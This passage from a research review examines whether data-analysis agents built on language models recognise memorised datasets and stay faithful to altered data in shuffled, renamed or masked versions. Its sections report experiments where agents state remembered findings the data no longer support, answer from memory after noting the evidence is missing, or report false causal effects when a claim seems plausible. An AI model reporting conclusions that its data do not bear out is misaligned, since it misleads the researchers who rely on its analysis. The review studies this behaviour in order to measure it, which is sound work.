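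However, naming the paper was not reliably associated with predicting the effect correctly, as no association remained statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. A model might reproduce a paper's title and authors but not its result. It might also predict the effect from ordinary economics, so recalling the paper would add little. With only 68 questions per model, a modest association could easily have gone undetected. *EconCausal* also warns that a model that can't name the source may still have stored its findings.

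### Economic statistics

National economic statistics are unusual because the published results are the rows of the dataset. Newspapers and official reports repeat each new figure for inflation, unemployment or growth. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) says models have probably memorized past values of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer prices, so it tests agents only on figures that the authorities have not yet released.

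In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) measured how much quarterly US economic data Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had stored. The model had no internet access, and they averaged ten answers to each question. Its answers for unemployment and inflation were fairly accurate back to the Second World War, though it tended to overstate low inflation before 1990. Its answers for growth in GDP and industrial production followed the general course of booms and recessions but missed many quarterly swings.

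This contrast may partly reflect how the two series behave. Unemployment changes slowly, so the model could have been nearly right for all four quarters of a year by remembering only that the rate was around 5%. GDP growth can jump from one quarter to the next, so the model would have needed to store many separate values to do as well.

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later. Crane and colleagues found that the model's answers about GDP growth mixed the first estimate with the revised ones, whichever they had asked for. They suggest that training text often doesn't make clear when it was written or which version of a figure it refers to. A model that has stored figures this way could give the approximate value in a row but not the exact one, and would fail a test for verbatim memorization.

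*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's inflation forecasts for past dates with forecasts it made in real time. When the prompt placed ChatGPT at an earlier date, it forecast about as well as standard methods, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. This pattern would appear if ChatGPT had memorized the past figures, although inflation may also have been harder to predict during the real-time test.

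A model told to ignore what it knows may still use it. Crane and colleagues found suggestive evidence that figures from later quarters influenced a model's estimates even when they told it to disregard future information. A tester who tells an agent to use only the supplied file therefore can't assume that its answer is free of remembered results.

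## Clues that survive when a dataset is nulled or renamed

Whether a model can connect an altered table with what it has stored depends on which clues remain in the file and the prompt.

The table below covers nine clues and six alterations, each applied separately. "Renamed" means the tester anonymizes the data table but leaves the research question unchanged. "Rescaled" means the tester subtracts each numerical column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. "Noise added" means the tester makes a small random change to every number.

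| Clue | Outcome shuffled | All columns shuffled | Outcome drawn at random | Renamed | Rescaled | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset name | stays | stays | stays | gone | stays | stays |
| Research question | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Column names | stay | stay | stay | gone | stay | stay |
| Category labels | stay | stay | stay | gone | stay | stay |
| Row count | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
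| Marginal distributions | stay | stay | all but outcome | stay | shape only | roughly |
| Exact numerical values | stay | stay | all but outcome | stay | gone | gone |
| Row order | all but outcome | gone | all but outcome | stays | stays | stays |
| Joint relationships | all but outcome | gone | all but outcome | stay | stay | roughly |

The three alterations on the left are the ones that null a dataset, and they leave its name, the research question, the headings, the labels and the row count unchanged. Renaming removes the words but leaves every number in place. Shuffling, renaming and rescaling a table together removes far more clues, but preserves the row count and the shape of each column's distribution. Deleting a few rows at random would change the row count.

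Shuffling only the outcome column leaves a file especially easy to recognize. In a nine-column table, eight of the nine values in each row would still match the original, including in the opening rows, which agents usually see first. If every column were shuffled separately, hardly any row would match.

The research question survives everything in the table and can be very specific. One BLADE question asks whether age, sex and help from another chimpanzee influence how efficiently western chimpanzees crack nuts. Few studies fit that description, so renaming the columns won't hide which one it is. To remove this clue, the tester would also have to reword the question in codes, such as "Is column 3 related to column 7?"

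### Counting people in the shuffled affairs data

One of the BLADE datasets is a survey of extramarital affairs that the economist Ray Fair analysed in 1978. The research question is whether having children makes affairs less common. Rewolinski and colleagues nulled the dataset by shuffling every column independently. In one run on the shuffled copy, the agent reported that 25.7% of the 171 people without children had had an affair in the past year, compared with 24.7% of the 430 people with children.

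These figures are enough to reconstruct the counts. The two groups total 601 people. Only 44 out of 171 rounds to 25.7%, and only 106 out of 430 rounds to 24.7%, so 150 people had had an affair. Testing the difference between the groups with these counts gives a p-value of 0.7826, the same value as in the agent's report.

| | Had an affair | No affair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No children | 44 | 127 | 171 |
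| Children | 106 | 324 | 430 |
| Total | 150 | 451 | 601 |

The R Documentation page *Fair's Extramarital Affairs Data*, which describes one public copy of the survey, also lists 601 observations. Shuffling keeps each column's marginal distribution, so the original file must also have 150 people who reported an affair and 171 people without children.

Once these totals are fixed, the number of childless people who had an affair determines the other three inner cells of the table. The shuffle replaced that number with a random one whose average is 171 × 150/601, or about 43. In this run it was 44. Rewolinski and colleagues note that the signal in the intact data runs opposite to the question, meaning that affairs were more common among people with children. The shuffle removed this relationship but left the rest of the fingerprint in place.

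The individual values are even more distinctive than the totals. The survey's age column contains 17.5, 22, 27 and so on up to 57, each standing for an age band. The column for years of marriage includes 0.125 and 0.417, and the number of affairs is always 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 or 12. Few other datasets are likely to have this combination of values, which remains after a full shuffle and any change of headings.

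Mild renaming would also be a poor disguise because public copies of Fair's survey already use several sets of variable names. The first R package has "children", "yearsmarried" and "affairs", R Documentation's *affairs* has "kids", "yrsmarr" and "naffairs", and R Documentation's *Extramarital Affairs Data* has "child", "ym" and "nbaffairs". A tester who changed "children" to "kids" would only be replacing one public name with another.

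Other shuffled BLADE datasets also kept their totals. The agent reported 629 children aged 4 to 14 at eight sites for one dataset, and 727 missing teeth among 13,422 sockets for another. Anyone who knew the original studies could recognize them from these figures.

None of this shows that the agent recognized the affairs survey. The agent answered "yes" to the research question, but it didn't mention Fair, the survey or any earlier result in its explanation. A row count is a clue only for a model that has linked that number with the dataset.

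### Four versions of the same dataset

Silvestri and colleagues tested how well models answer questions about a table when different parts of it are missing or false. They used eight public datasets and made four versions of each.

- **Real** is the cleaned dataset with its original names and values.
- **Like** fills each column with values drawn at random from the same column of the original. It keeps the marginal distributions approximately and destroys all relationships between columns, so it is in effect a null dataset.
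- **Swapped** keeps the headings but consistently replaces every value with another. It reflects numbers within the column's range, so that among the six imaginary workers, aged 22 to 55, an age of 22 becomes 55 and 27 becomes 50. It also exchanges category labels, for instance "yes" for "no".
- **Obfuscated** replaces the column names and category labels with codes, and the prompt no longer names the dataset. The numbers stay the same.

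For each version, they planned 200 completion questions and 200 existence questions, each with five options. A completion question shows a row with about a fifth of its columns hidden and asks which values belong there. An existence question shows five whole rows and asks which one is in the dataset. The questions focused on rows with unusual combinations of values, because a model is less likely to guess those from general patterns.

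Silvestri and colleagues compared each model with three simple programs. One guessed at random and was right 20% of the time on average. The other two used the marginal distributions of the real data. One of these always chose the option with the most common values, and the other chose common values more often than rare ones. The researchers called a dataset contaminated for a model if the model beat random guessing on the real version at a significance threshold of 0.01.

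By this rule, they found contamination in four of the eight datasets: Titanic, Adult, Iris and one on credit card clients. They found none in the other four, or in a synthetic dataset that no model could have seen. The table gives the share of completion questions answered correctly, averaged over the six models with published verdicts.

| Version | Titanic | Adult | Iris | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
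| Real | 47% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| Like | 41% | 47% | 27% | 30% |
| Swapped | 23% | 19% | 13% | 23% |
| Obfuscated | 25% | 18% | 21% | 54% |

On Titanic, the models' accuracy fell only from 47% to 41% when the rows were replaced with random combinations of values. The visible part of such a row contains no information about the hidden part, so the models must have relied on knowing which values are common. That knowledge helps because the wrong options come from the set of values in a column, where a rare value seems to count as much as a common one. On the real version, four of the six models also beat at least one of the two programs that used the real marginal distributions.

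Accuracy fell almost to chance on the swapped and obfuscated versions. Silvestri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' prior knowledge was tied to the original names and values. The swapped results for Iris support this, since the models averaged 13%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The models may have kept choosing values typical of real irises, although the table they were given followed different rules.

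The verdicts overstate the case for contamination, because someone who had never seen the dataset could also beat random guessing. In a published example from the Adult dataset, the row describes a man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week, and the hidden columns include his occupation. One of the five options gives a professional occupation and the others give clerical work or farming, so the right answer is easy to guess. No model significantly beat the two informed programs on Adult.

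The credit dataset is doubtful for another reason. The models did slightly better after Silvestri and colleagues removed all the names, so they didn't need the names to answer. The dataset contains bills from successive months, and a model could probably estimate a missing bill from the ones around it.

The "like" results show that models can still apply what they know about a column after a full shuffle, but not that they can recognize the shuffled table. The prompt named the dataset in every version except the obfuscated one. That version removed the dataset's name, headings and labels together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A direct test of recognition would give the model an altered file without its name and ask where the data came from.

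### Small changes to memorized rows

Bordt and colleagues made gentler changes to the datasets, which help separate memory of exact rows from an understanding of what the columns mean. They showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty labelled rows and asked them for the label of another row, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived. The models answered directly, without writing code. They presented each dataset in four formats.

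The original format left the data as in the public file and named the dataset in the prompt. The perturbed format kept the dataset's name but changed individual digits slightly and altered identifiers such as passengers' names. The task format reworded the headings ("BMI" became "Body mass index"), rounded the numbers and removed the dataset's name from the prompt. The statistical format rescaled the numbers, replaced the headings with X1, X2 and so on, and turned text into codes.

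The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent on five popular datasets and four novel ones.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| ACS Income (novel) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| ICU (novel) | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
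| FICO (novel) | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| ACS Travel (novel) | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |

Titanic has the largest drop between the original and perturbed formats, 14 points. The changes should hardly have affected the problem's difficulty, and logistic regression reached only 79% on this dataset, so GPT-4's 96% depended largely on recalling individual passengers. The prompt still named the dataset after the change, so GPT-4 could still identify the dataset but could no longer recall the row. Passengers' names were probably the most useful clue, since public records also list who survived.

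Scores on the other four popular datasets fell by 0 to 4 points at this step. Memory of exact rows clearly helped on Titanic, but the evidence that it helped on the others is weak. From the original to the task format, scores fell by about 6 points on average on the popular datasets and rose by about 1 on the novel ones. Bordt and colleagues conclude from this contrast that memorization had inflated the scores on the popular datasets.

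Titanic's further drop from 80% to 65% probably came from the statistical format, which hid the meaning of the columns and the natural scale of the numbers. GPT-4 had been using both. The four novel datasets lost 9 to 20 points at the same step, 15.5 on average, although GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorized them. A tester who saw only Titanic's fall from 96% to 65% might attribute all 31 points to memorization, but about half of them probably come from the loss of meaning.

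These results date from 2024, and the effects may differ in size for current agents. An agent that writes code could fit a logistic regression to data in the statistical format with little or no loss in predictive accuracy. It would still need to know what the columns mean to decide which variables to adjust for and whether a relationship makes sense.

### Companies behind masked text

Economists face a similar problem when they ask a model to "forecast" an event that happened before its training cutoff. Some mask company names and dates so that the model can't recall the outcome. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could identify the company anyway.

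Lopez-Lira and colleagues used transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its latest results with investors. After masking had removed names, places, dates and numbers, GPT-4o still identified one call as the furniture company Ethan Allen's from the first quarter of 2018. The remaining text mentions design centers, a retail division with a backlog of orders and a recent change in the tax laws. Each detail narrows the choice of company or date, although the researchers describe the text as generic business language.

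GPT-4o identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of the calls from each of seven leading technology companies. For Apple, it also gave the correct quarter and year 93.2% of the time. These companies are among the most discussed in the world, so the figures are probably far above the average for all companies. Likewise, a famous BLADE study is probably easier to identify than a typical research paper.

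*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested a wider range of companies with a multiple-choice question. In each of 400 cases, models read masked news and chose among four companies from the same sector and of similar size. Commercial models picked the right one in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a method that didn't read the news. A model with openly available weights reached only 32%. Choosing among four companies is much easier than naming one without help. Recognition also didn't necessarily affect the forecasts, since restoring the names did not improve the predictions of the one model for which the paper describes this comparison.

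Masking works better when the data contain less text. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of trading agents, replaces stock symbols with aliases and calendar dates with day numbers in both the prompt and every tool result. It reports that ten attackers who tried to undo this recovered both the stock and the date at most 1.5% of the time, so masking doesn't always fail. That figure excludes cases where an attacker found only the stock or only the date, so partial recognition could have been more common.

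The amount and kind of remaining detail probably explain much of the difference. An earnings call describes what a company does, while a masked price series mostly shows how much a price moves. Numerical data can reveal more when it is only partly masked. *CAME* (2026), which forecasts company revenue, replaced only the company's name, and warns that the exact fiscal periods, currency, revenue size and revenue history could still identify the company. A research table falls between these cases. Its numbers alone provide few clues, but the research question and column descriptions provide more, as the text of an earnings call does.

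Testers can check whether a renamed or nulled dataset is still recognizable by asking a model to identify it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a similar check for masked text, in which a model must give its best guess of the company, industry and date, even if it is unsure. If it identifies the company or the date, the text goes on to a further step instead of being accepted. The same check would be easy to run on a nulled dataset, with the research question included because the agent will see that too.

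A failed guess doesn't prove that the disguise works. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model could fail to name the company and still apply what it has learned about the industry or the wider economy in that period. Similarly, an agent might not recognize the study on instructors' beauty but still remember that studies of this kind usually find an effect.

### The cost of disguise

The meanings of the columns often identify a study, but a competent analyst needs them too. In the affairs survey, the value 12 in the outcome column stands for monthly, weekly or daily, so the column's average isn't a number of affairs. An agent that sees this column only as "f1" can't know that. It also can't know that "f4" is the length of the marriage, which an analyst would want to adjust for because couples who have been married longer are more likely to have children.

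Heavy disguise therefore changes what a null probe measures. Agents may manufacture findings partly because they can tell a plausible story about children and marriage, which they can't do for f5 and f1. Disguise could then lower the false-positive rate for reasons unrelated to memory. It could also raise the rate if an agent that doesn't understand the columns tries many arbitrary combinations. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in forecasting, where poor results on masked data could mean that the model lacks skill or that the masking removed information it needed.

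Some evidence suggests that lightly disguising a dataset has little effect on a model's results. GPT-4's accuracy on the novel datasets didn't fall when Bordt and colleagues reworded the headings and rounded the numbers. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the column names with names like "feature1" and "feature2" in a fifth of their runs. On each intact dataset, the type of change they made to the names, the prompt or the extra columns explained less than 6% of the variation in the agent's answers. With five groups of twenty runs, chance alone would explain about 4% on average. But the agents still had the research question and a description of the dataset, so they kept most of the context and most of the clues to the study's identity.

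Misleading names seem to do more harm than missing ones. In a separate experiment with a different agent, Rewolinski and colleagues rearranged the column names so that they no longer matched the values. This tended to disturb the agent's conclusions more than the other changes they tried. Giving a famous dataset an invented setting, such as presenting the affairs survey as data on employees changing jobs, carries a similar risk if the values don't fit the new story.

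Removing names can improve a model's answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model made better forecasts from anonymized headlines than from the originals, even though its training covered the period. The suggested reason is that general knowledge about a company distracted the model from the news. A change in answers after masking therefore isn't necessarily due to memorized outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tries to diagnose how a model's knowledge affects its forecasts instead of removing that knowledge.

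A tester can estimate the effect of the context lost in a disguise by applying the same disguise to data that no model has seen. Bordt and colleagues' comparison of popular and novel datasets already has this design, which would also work for null probes. The tester runs the agent on a famous null dataset and on a new one, each with and without the disguise. Suppose the false-positive rate falls from 40% to 20% on the famous dataset and from 30% to 25% on the new one. The 5-point fall on the new dataset is the effect of losing context, and the other 15 points on the famous dataset are the estimated effect of recognition. This estimate assumes that the agent relies on context equally in both datasets, so the new one should have a similar subject and a similar kind of question.

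## What agents report when the data contradict what they remember

The third premise of the argument against famous datasets is that an agent's memory of a dataset changes what it reports. Researchers have tested this premise, or a close variant of it, by changing the data while keeping the context the same.

Suppose an agent receives the data on instructors' beauty with the ratings shuffled, and it remembers that attractive instructors get better ratings. It can report the remembered result, which is a false positive. It can report that the data show no relationship. Or it can point out that the file doesn't match what is known about this dataset and that someone may have altered it. An agent can also combine these responses, for example by noting that the expected relationship is missing but still answering from memory.

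### Examples with flipped labels

Researchers studied a simple form of this conflict before agents were common. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, it can label a film review after seeing several others labelled "positive" or "negative". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in such examples, so that an enthusiastic review would be labelled "negative". Small models kept to the usual meanings of the labels. Large models could follow the flipped examples, even though they may have learned the usual meanings more strongly.

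The researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Knowing the language doesn't help a model guess which reviews are "foo", so it has to work out the rule from the examples. Larger models were better at this too. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, made models better at learning the rule, but it increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

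An expectation can still affect a model that is able to override it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared performance with ordinary and flipped labels at the largest number of examples each test allowed. Models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. If they had relied only on the examples, flipping the labels would have made no difference.

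These models labelled text directly. An agent runs code and sees the result, which should be harder to ignore than a pattern across a few examples. But later experiments on agents use the same two ideas of reversing a relationship and hiding the words that create an expectation.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

The most direct test on agents comes from Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* They used BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many cells. Its 193 questions come from the conclusions of 41 published studies. Only 22 of them could be decided by calculating a single statistic from the data, and the data didn't support the official answer for four of those, which left 18.

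One of the 18 questions is which gene was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. To check this answer, Zhang and Li took each gene's average activity in endothelial cells and subtracted its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 had the largest difference. They then made three altered versions of the data.

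| Version | Change to the data | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit | Cells and genes reordered, identifiers renamed | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawal | PECAM1 deleted | none |
| Reversal | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 |

Zhang and Li call the harmless edit a "null" intervention, but it leaves the evidence in the file, so it isn't nulling in the sense used here. They recalculated the statistic for every version to confirm that each edit had worked. They also rewrote all the files, including the originals, in one standard way, because during development an agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

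The tests covered three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, two GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Sonnet 5 in the biomedical agent Biomni. The agents had no internet access and got the same prompt with every version. Each had to choose an option and state how well the data supported it.

Let $a(E)$ be the agent's answer on the original data, and $a(E_w)$ and $a(E_r)$ its answers after withdrawal and reversal. The official answer is $c^*$, and $c'$ is the answer that the reversed data support. Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as

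$$\Pr\big[a(E)=c^*,\ \text{and } a(E_w)\neq a(E)\ \text{or the agent flags } E_w,\ \text{and } a(E_r)=c'\big].$$

An agent counts only if it answers correctly on the original data, reacts when the evidence disappears, and changes its answer when the evidence supports a different one. "Flags" means that the agent says the data don't support an answer, whether or not it suspects that anyone altered them.

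| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flagged withdrawal | Followed reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 28% | 67% | 39% |

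On average, the three Claude models in Claude Code answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%. After a reversal, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Random variation between runs can't explain much of this, because answers on the original data and on the harmlessly edited version agreed 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the same file.

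Haiku's lead is less impressive than it looks because its score includes cases where it changed its answer after withdrawal without mentioning that evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit flag, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

An agent that keeps the original answer could also be answering the literal question correctly. The hamstring question, for example, asks which gene *was used* to identify the cells, and the researchers used PECAM1 whatever the altered file contains. However, most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict with the data, so they give no sign that the agent weighed the data against that answer. In their own ratings, the agents claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

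### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent could fail to follow reversed data because it analyses them badly or because it already has an answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced each gene's name with a code such as G21386 in ten questions and their data, leaving the numbers unchanged. The table shows the averages for the three Claude models.

| Measure | Real gene names | Codes |
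|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversal | 58% | 93% |
| Flagged withdrawal | 34% | 44% |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the names hidden and no access to the data, the models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the data, they did almost as well as when the names were visible, so they didn't need the names for the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when the names were visible. Lack of skill therefore can't explain most of their failures with visible names. The rates for the two GPT agents also rose, from 53% each to 93% and 87%.

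Zhang and Li caution that hiding the names removes other cues as well as the remembered answer. They therefore take the experiment as evidence that prior knowledge is an important explanation, but don't claim it is the only one.

Another of their comparisons seems to count against the explanation that memory competes with the data, but the conflict disappears when one question is excluded. Agents followed the reversal in 62% of the runs where the model had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others, where the explanation predicts a higher figure. The published percentages imply that this second group had only about 28 runs. Nine of them came from a question about disease activity that allows a second valid analysis, and none of those nine followed the reversal. Without that question, agents followed the reversal in about 16 of the remaining 19 runs, or 84%, though these runs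 come from only a handful of questions.

The experiment is better evidence about general knowledge than about memorized findings. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, so a model could choose it without having read the hamstring study. When Zhang and Li removed the study's background from the prompt, accuracy without data fell only from 83% to 78%. On one question about the retina, however, the models recognized the study from its background and recalled which cells it had found to express the genes linked to a form of blindness. They could still answer this question without data in 80% of runs even when codes replaced the gene names. Excluding the question hardly changes the other results, so recall of that study doesn't explain them.

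### Withdrawal as the nearest match to a null probe

Withdrawal is a better guide than reversal to what agents would do in a null probe. Both withdrawal and a null probe remove the support for the published result without putting another result in its place, while reversed data support a different answer. The Claude models stated that the data couldn't decide the question in only 35% of withdrawal runs, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. The benchmark's scoring still awarded them 77% of the credit.

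Hiding the gene names helped less with withdrawal than with reversal, probably because the questions were multiple choice. If the right gene is missing from the file, an agent can test the other three, find that none of them fits, and choose the one it couldn't test. This requires no memory of biology, and some agents gave this explanation when the genes were labeled with codes. An agent can't use this kind of elimination in an ordinary null probe, because it can always answer "no".

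Zhang and Li also ran a version of the test that gave models the extra option of answering that the data were insufficient. The Claude models chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs, 6% of reversal runs and none of the runs on intact data. Credit for the original answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. In one withdrawal run without the extra option, Sonnet 5 reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was absent, then gave the original answer and attributed it partly to "prior knowledge". With the extra option and the same data, it abstained. Much of the apparent reliance on memory in the main results therefore came from having to pick an answer.

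Two differences make it hard to apply the 31% to null probes. Agents may have inferred from the extra option that evidence could be missing. A deleted gene is also easy to notice, whereas the shuffled BLADE datasets of Rewolinski and colleagues still contain every column, so an agent has to run an analysis to discover that a relationship is gone.

### Agents with little to remember

Zhang and Li also tested four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of synthetic genetics data, where no published result could conflict with the data. In two of them, the withdrawal consisted of shuffling the measured traits or the donors' genetic variants, which produced real null datasets. The agents fitted a model and reported no effect, and they did not remark in any run that a signal was missing. A good analyst should do the same with a null dataset, so this gives some reason to think that agents can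 handle shuffled data when they have no remembered answer.

The agents also followed reversals in these problems, although often imprecisely. In one problem, they had to estimate how the strength of loops in folded DNA differed between patients and controls. Opus 5.5 estimated the difference at 1.87, and at −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so both answers were too far off to pass, but the estimate reversed exactly as it should have. Across the four problems, the Claude models' answers changed as they should in 53% of cases, while repeated runs on identical data agreed in 47%, so limited precision seems to have been the main obstacle. The contrast with the single-cell questions isn't a clean test of memory, though, because the agents also had to give numbers here instead of choosing from a set of answers.

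Wan and Zhu (2026) ran a more realistic experiment with *TwinLab-Bench*, a benchmark of 52 tasks based on the records of real laboratories. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters reads about 30% too low and the agent has to find out why. The agent receives the laboratory's notes and data up to a certain date, designs its own experiments within a budget and writes a report. Another AI agent plays the laboratory, looking up recorded results or calculating new ones with programs based on the laboratory's data.

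To check for memorization, Wan and Zhu changed the true cause of the problem in 11 cases and kept the briefing word for word. They took each new cause from a documented case of the same kind of problem. An agent that relied on memory of the source study would report the old cause. In one case, the agent never ran an experiment that touched the changed part, so that case could not be judged. In 8 of the other 10, the agent's conclusion matched the new cause. In the remaining two, it either got only the direction right or reached a consistent conclusion without verifying it. The agent did not mention the source study in any run.

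Eight out of ten is better than the 61% of reversals that the Claude models followed in the single-cell questions, but the sample is small. An agent that followed the changed evidence 61% of the time would have about an 18% chance of doing so in at least eight of ten cases.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, since Opus 5.5 was tested in both experiments and followed only 59% of the single-cell reversals. It could remember much less about the TwinLab-Bench tasks. It had answered 85% of the single-cell questions correctly without data, whereas in a closed-book test of all 52 TwinLab-Bench tasks, it recalled the source's conclusion for none and worked out the answer for two. It could name the source of nine tasks, but it scored about the same on those (43.3 out of 100) as on the 22 whose source it didn't recognize (43.2).

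The answer format also differed. TwinLab-Bench agents write a free-form report, and in some tasks the right conclusion is that the question can't be decided within the budget, while the single-cell questions forced agents to choose an option. The new causes in TwinLab-Bench were also plausible, whereas an agent has good reason to doubt single-cell data in which PAX7, a muscle gene, marks the lining of blood vessels. But implausibility seems to matter only a little, since Zhang and Li found that agents followed 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, compared with 61% overall.

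When Zhang and Li hid the gene names, the agents could recall almost nothing useful and followed 93% of reversals. TwinLab-Bench is also good evidence that agents follow surprising data when they have no strong expectation, but it doesn't show that they would do so on a famous dataset whose result they remember.

A system can also limit the influence of memory by taking the final decision away from the model. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) present DiscoPER, a system that searches data for patterns without being given a question. They tested it on 800 wildlife observations after altering five well-known ecological patterns. For example, they moved 70% of the fungus sightings into spring, although fungi usually fruit in autumn. They also gave the birds the same latitude all year, which removed any sign of migration.

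The language model kept proposing hypotheses from its own knowledge. But DiscoPER accepts a hypothesis only if the effect is large enough and the p-value is at most 0.05, both in the data used to develop the analysis and in a held-out part on which it can run the analysis only once. This rule rejected proposals the data didn't support, and the accepted findings matched the altered patterns. The model's memory influenced which hypotheses were tested, but the fixed rule determined which were accepted. Most data-analysis agents have no such rule, and the model writes the conclusion itself.

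### The same numbers under different names

The experiments so far changed the data and kept the names. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) instead gave agents identical synthetic data under different names, only some of which fitted what the model already believed.

In the medical part of the study, each dataset had 20,000 invented patient records, and the question was whether an exposure causes pharyngeal (throat) cancer. Yang described the exposure as regular alcohol use, as COVID-19 vaccination or as "Exposure X". He had first asked each model many times which of two claims was more likely. In all four models' answers, alcohol ranked as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

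One version of the data contained no effect. Each agent analysed it 50 times under each name, which amounted to repeating a null probe with different expectations. The table shows how often the agents wrongly concluded that the exposure caused cancer.

| Agent | Vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
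| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% |

For three of the four agents, the false-positive rate rose steadily with the plausibility of the claim. GLM-5.2 reported a false effect about four times as often under the name "alcohol" as under "vaccination", even though the numbers were the same. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this pattern.

Yang designed the data so that agents would find a harmful effect that didn't exist if they adjusted for medication use and doctor's visits recorded after the exposure. GLM-5.2 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 20% of its alcohol runs and none of its vaccination runs. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 12% and 0%. Yang sees this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, or choosing or judging evidence to favour a conclusion one already holds.

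But the mistake can't account for most of the false positives. Opus 4.8 never preferred such an analysis in the alcohol runs but still reported a false effect in 24% of them. The estimates also differed little between the names. Yang's agents reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of disease in exposed and unexposed people and equal 1 when the odds are the same. GLM-5.2's average was 1.08 for vaccination and 1.14 for alcohol, and Opus 4.8's averages were nearly identical. The agents seem mostly to have drawn different conclusions from similar estimates.

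That isn't necessarily irrational. Bayes' rule says that the odds of a claim after seeing the data are

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}{\Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}.$$

If the data are three times as likely when there is no effect, the last term is 1/3. An analyst who began 95% sure that alcohol causes this cancer has prior odds of 19 to 1. Updating correctly on the data lowers these to about 6.3 to 1, so the analyst is still 86% sure. The same update would leave someone who gave vaccination a 5% chance of causing the cancer at under 2%.

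Whether an agent is wrong to answer "yes" therefore depends on the question. Yang asked for the agent's best causal interpretation, and an agent could reasonably use outside knowledge to answer that. If a null probe asks whether *these data* show an effect, a remembered result doesn't justify saying that they do. A tester who doesn't make clear which question the agent should answer may count a sensible judgement about alcohol as a fabricated finding.

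Expectations can also hide real effects. In another version of the data, the exposure did cause cancer. GLM-5.2 found this effect in all its alcohol runs but in only 12% of its vaccination runs. The vaccination figure rose to 28% when Yang stated that he wanted the total causal effect, and to 46% when he also made clear which variables had been measured after the exposure.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* when they assigned opposing beliefs to agents. The agents tried different analyses of the same data, preferred the ones that suited their beliefs, and often reached opposite conclusions. Yang's agents had no assigned beliefs, so his results are closer to ordinary use.

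Yang's data were invented, so no agent could have memorized them. The experiment shows that general expectations can change the false-positive rate. Memory of a particular published result may do the same, perhaps more strongly if the model is more certain of it. But none of these experiments gave agents a famous dataset with its effect removed and compared their reports with and without clues to its identity.

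### Agents that flag the data

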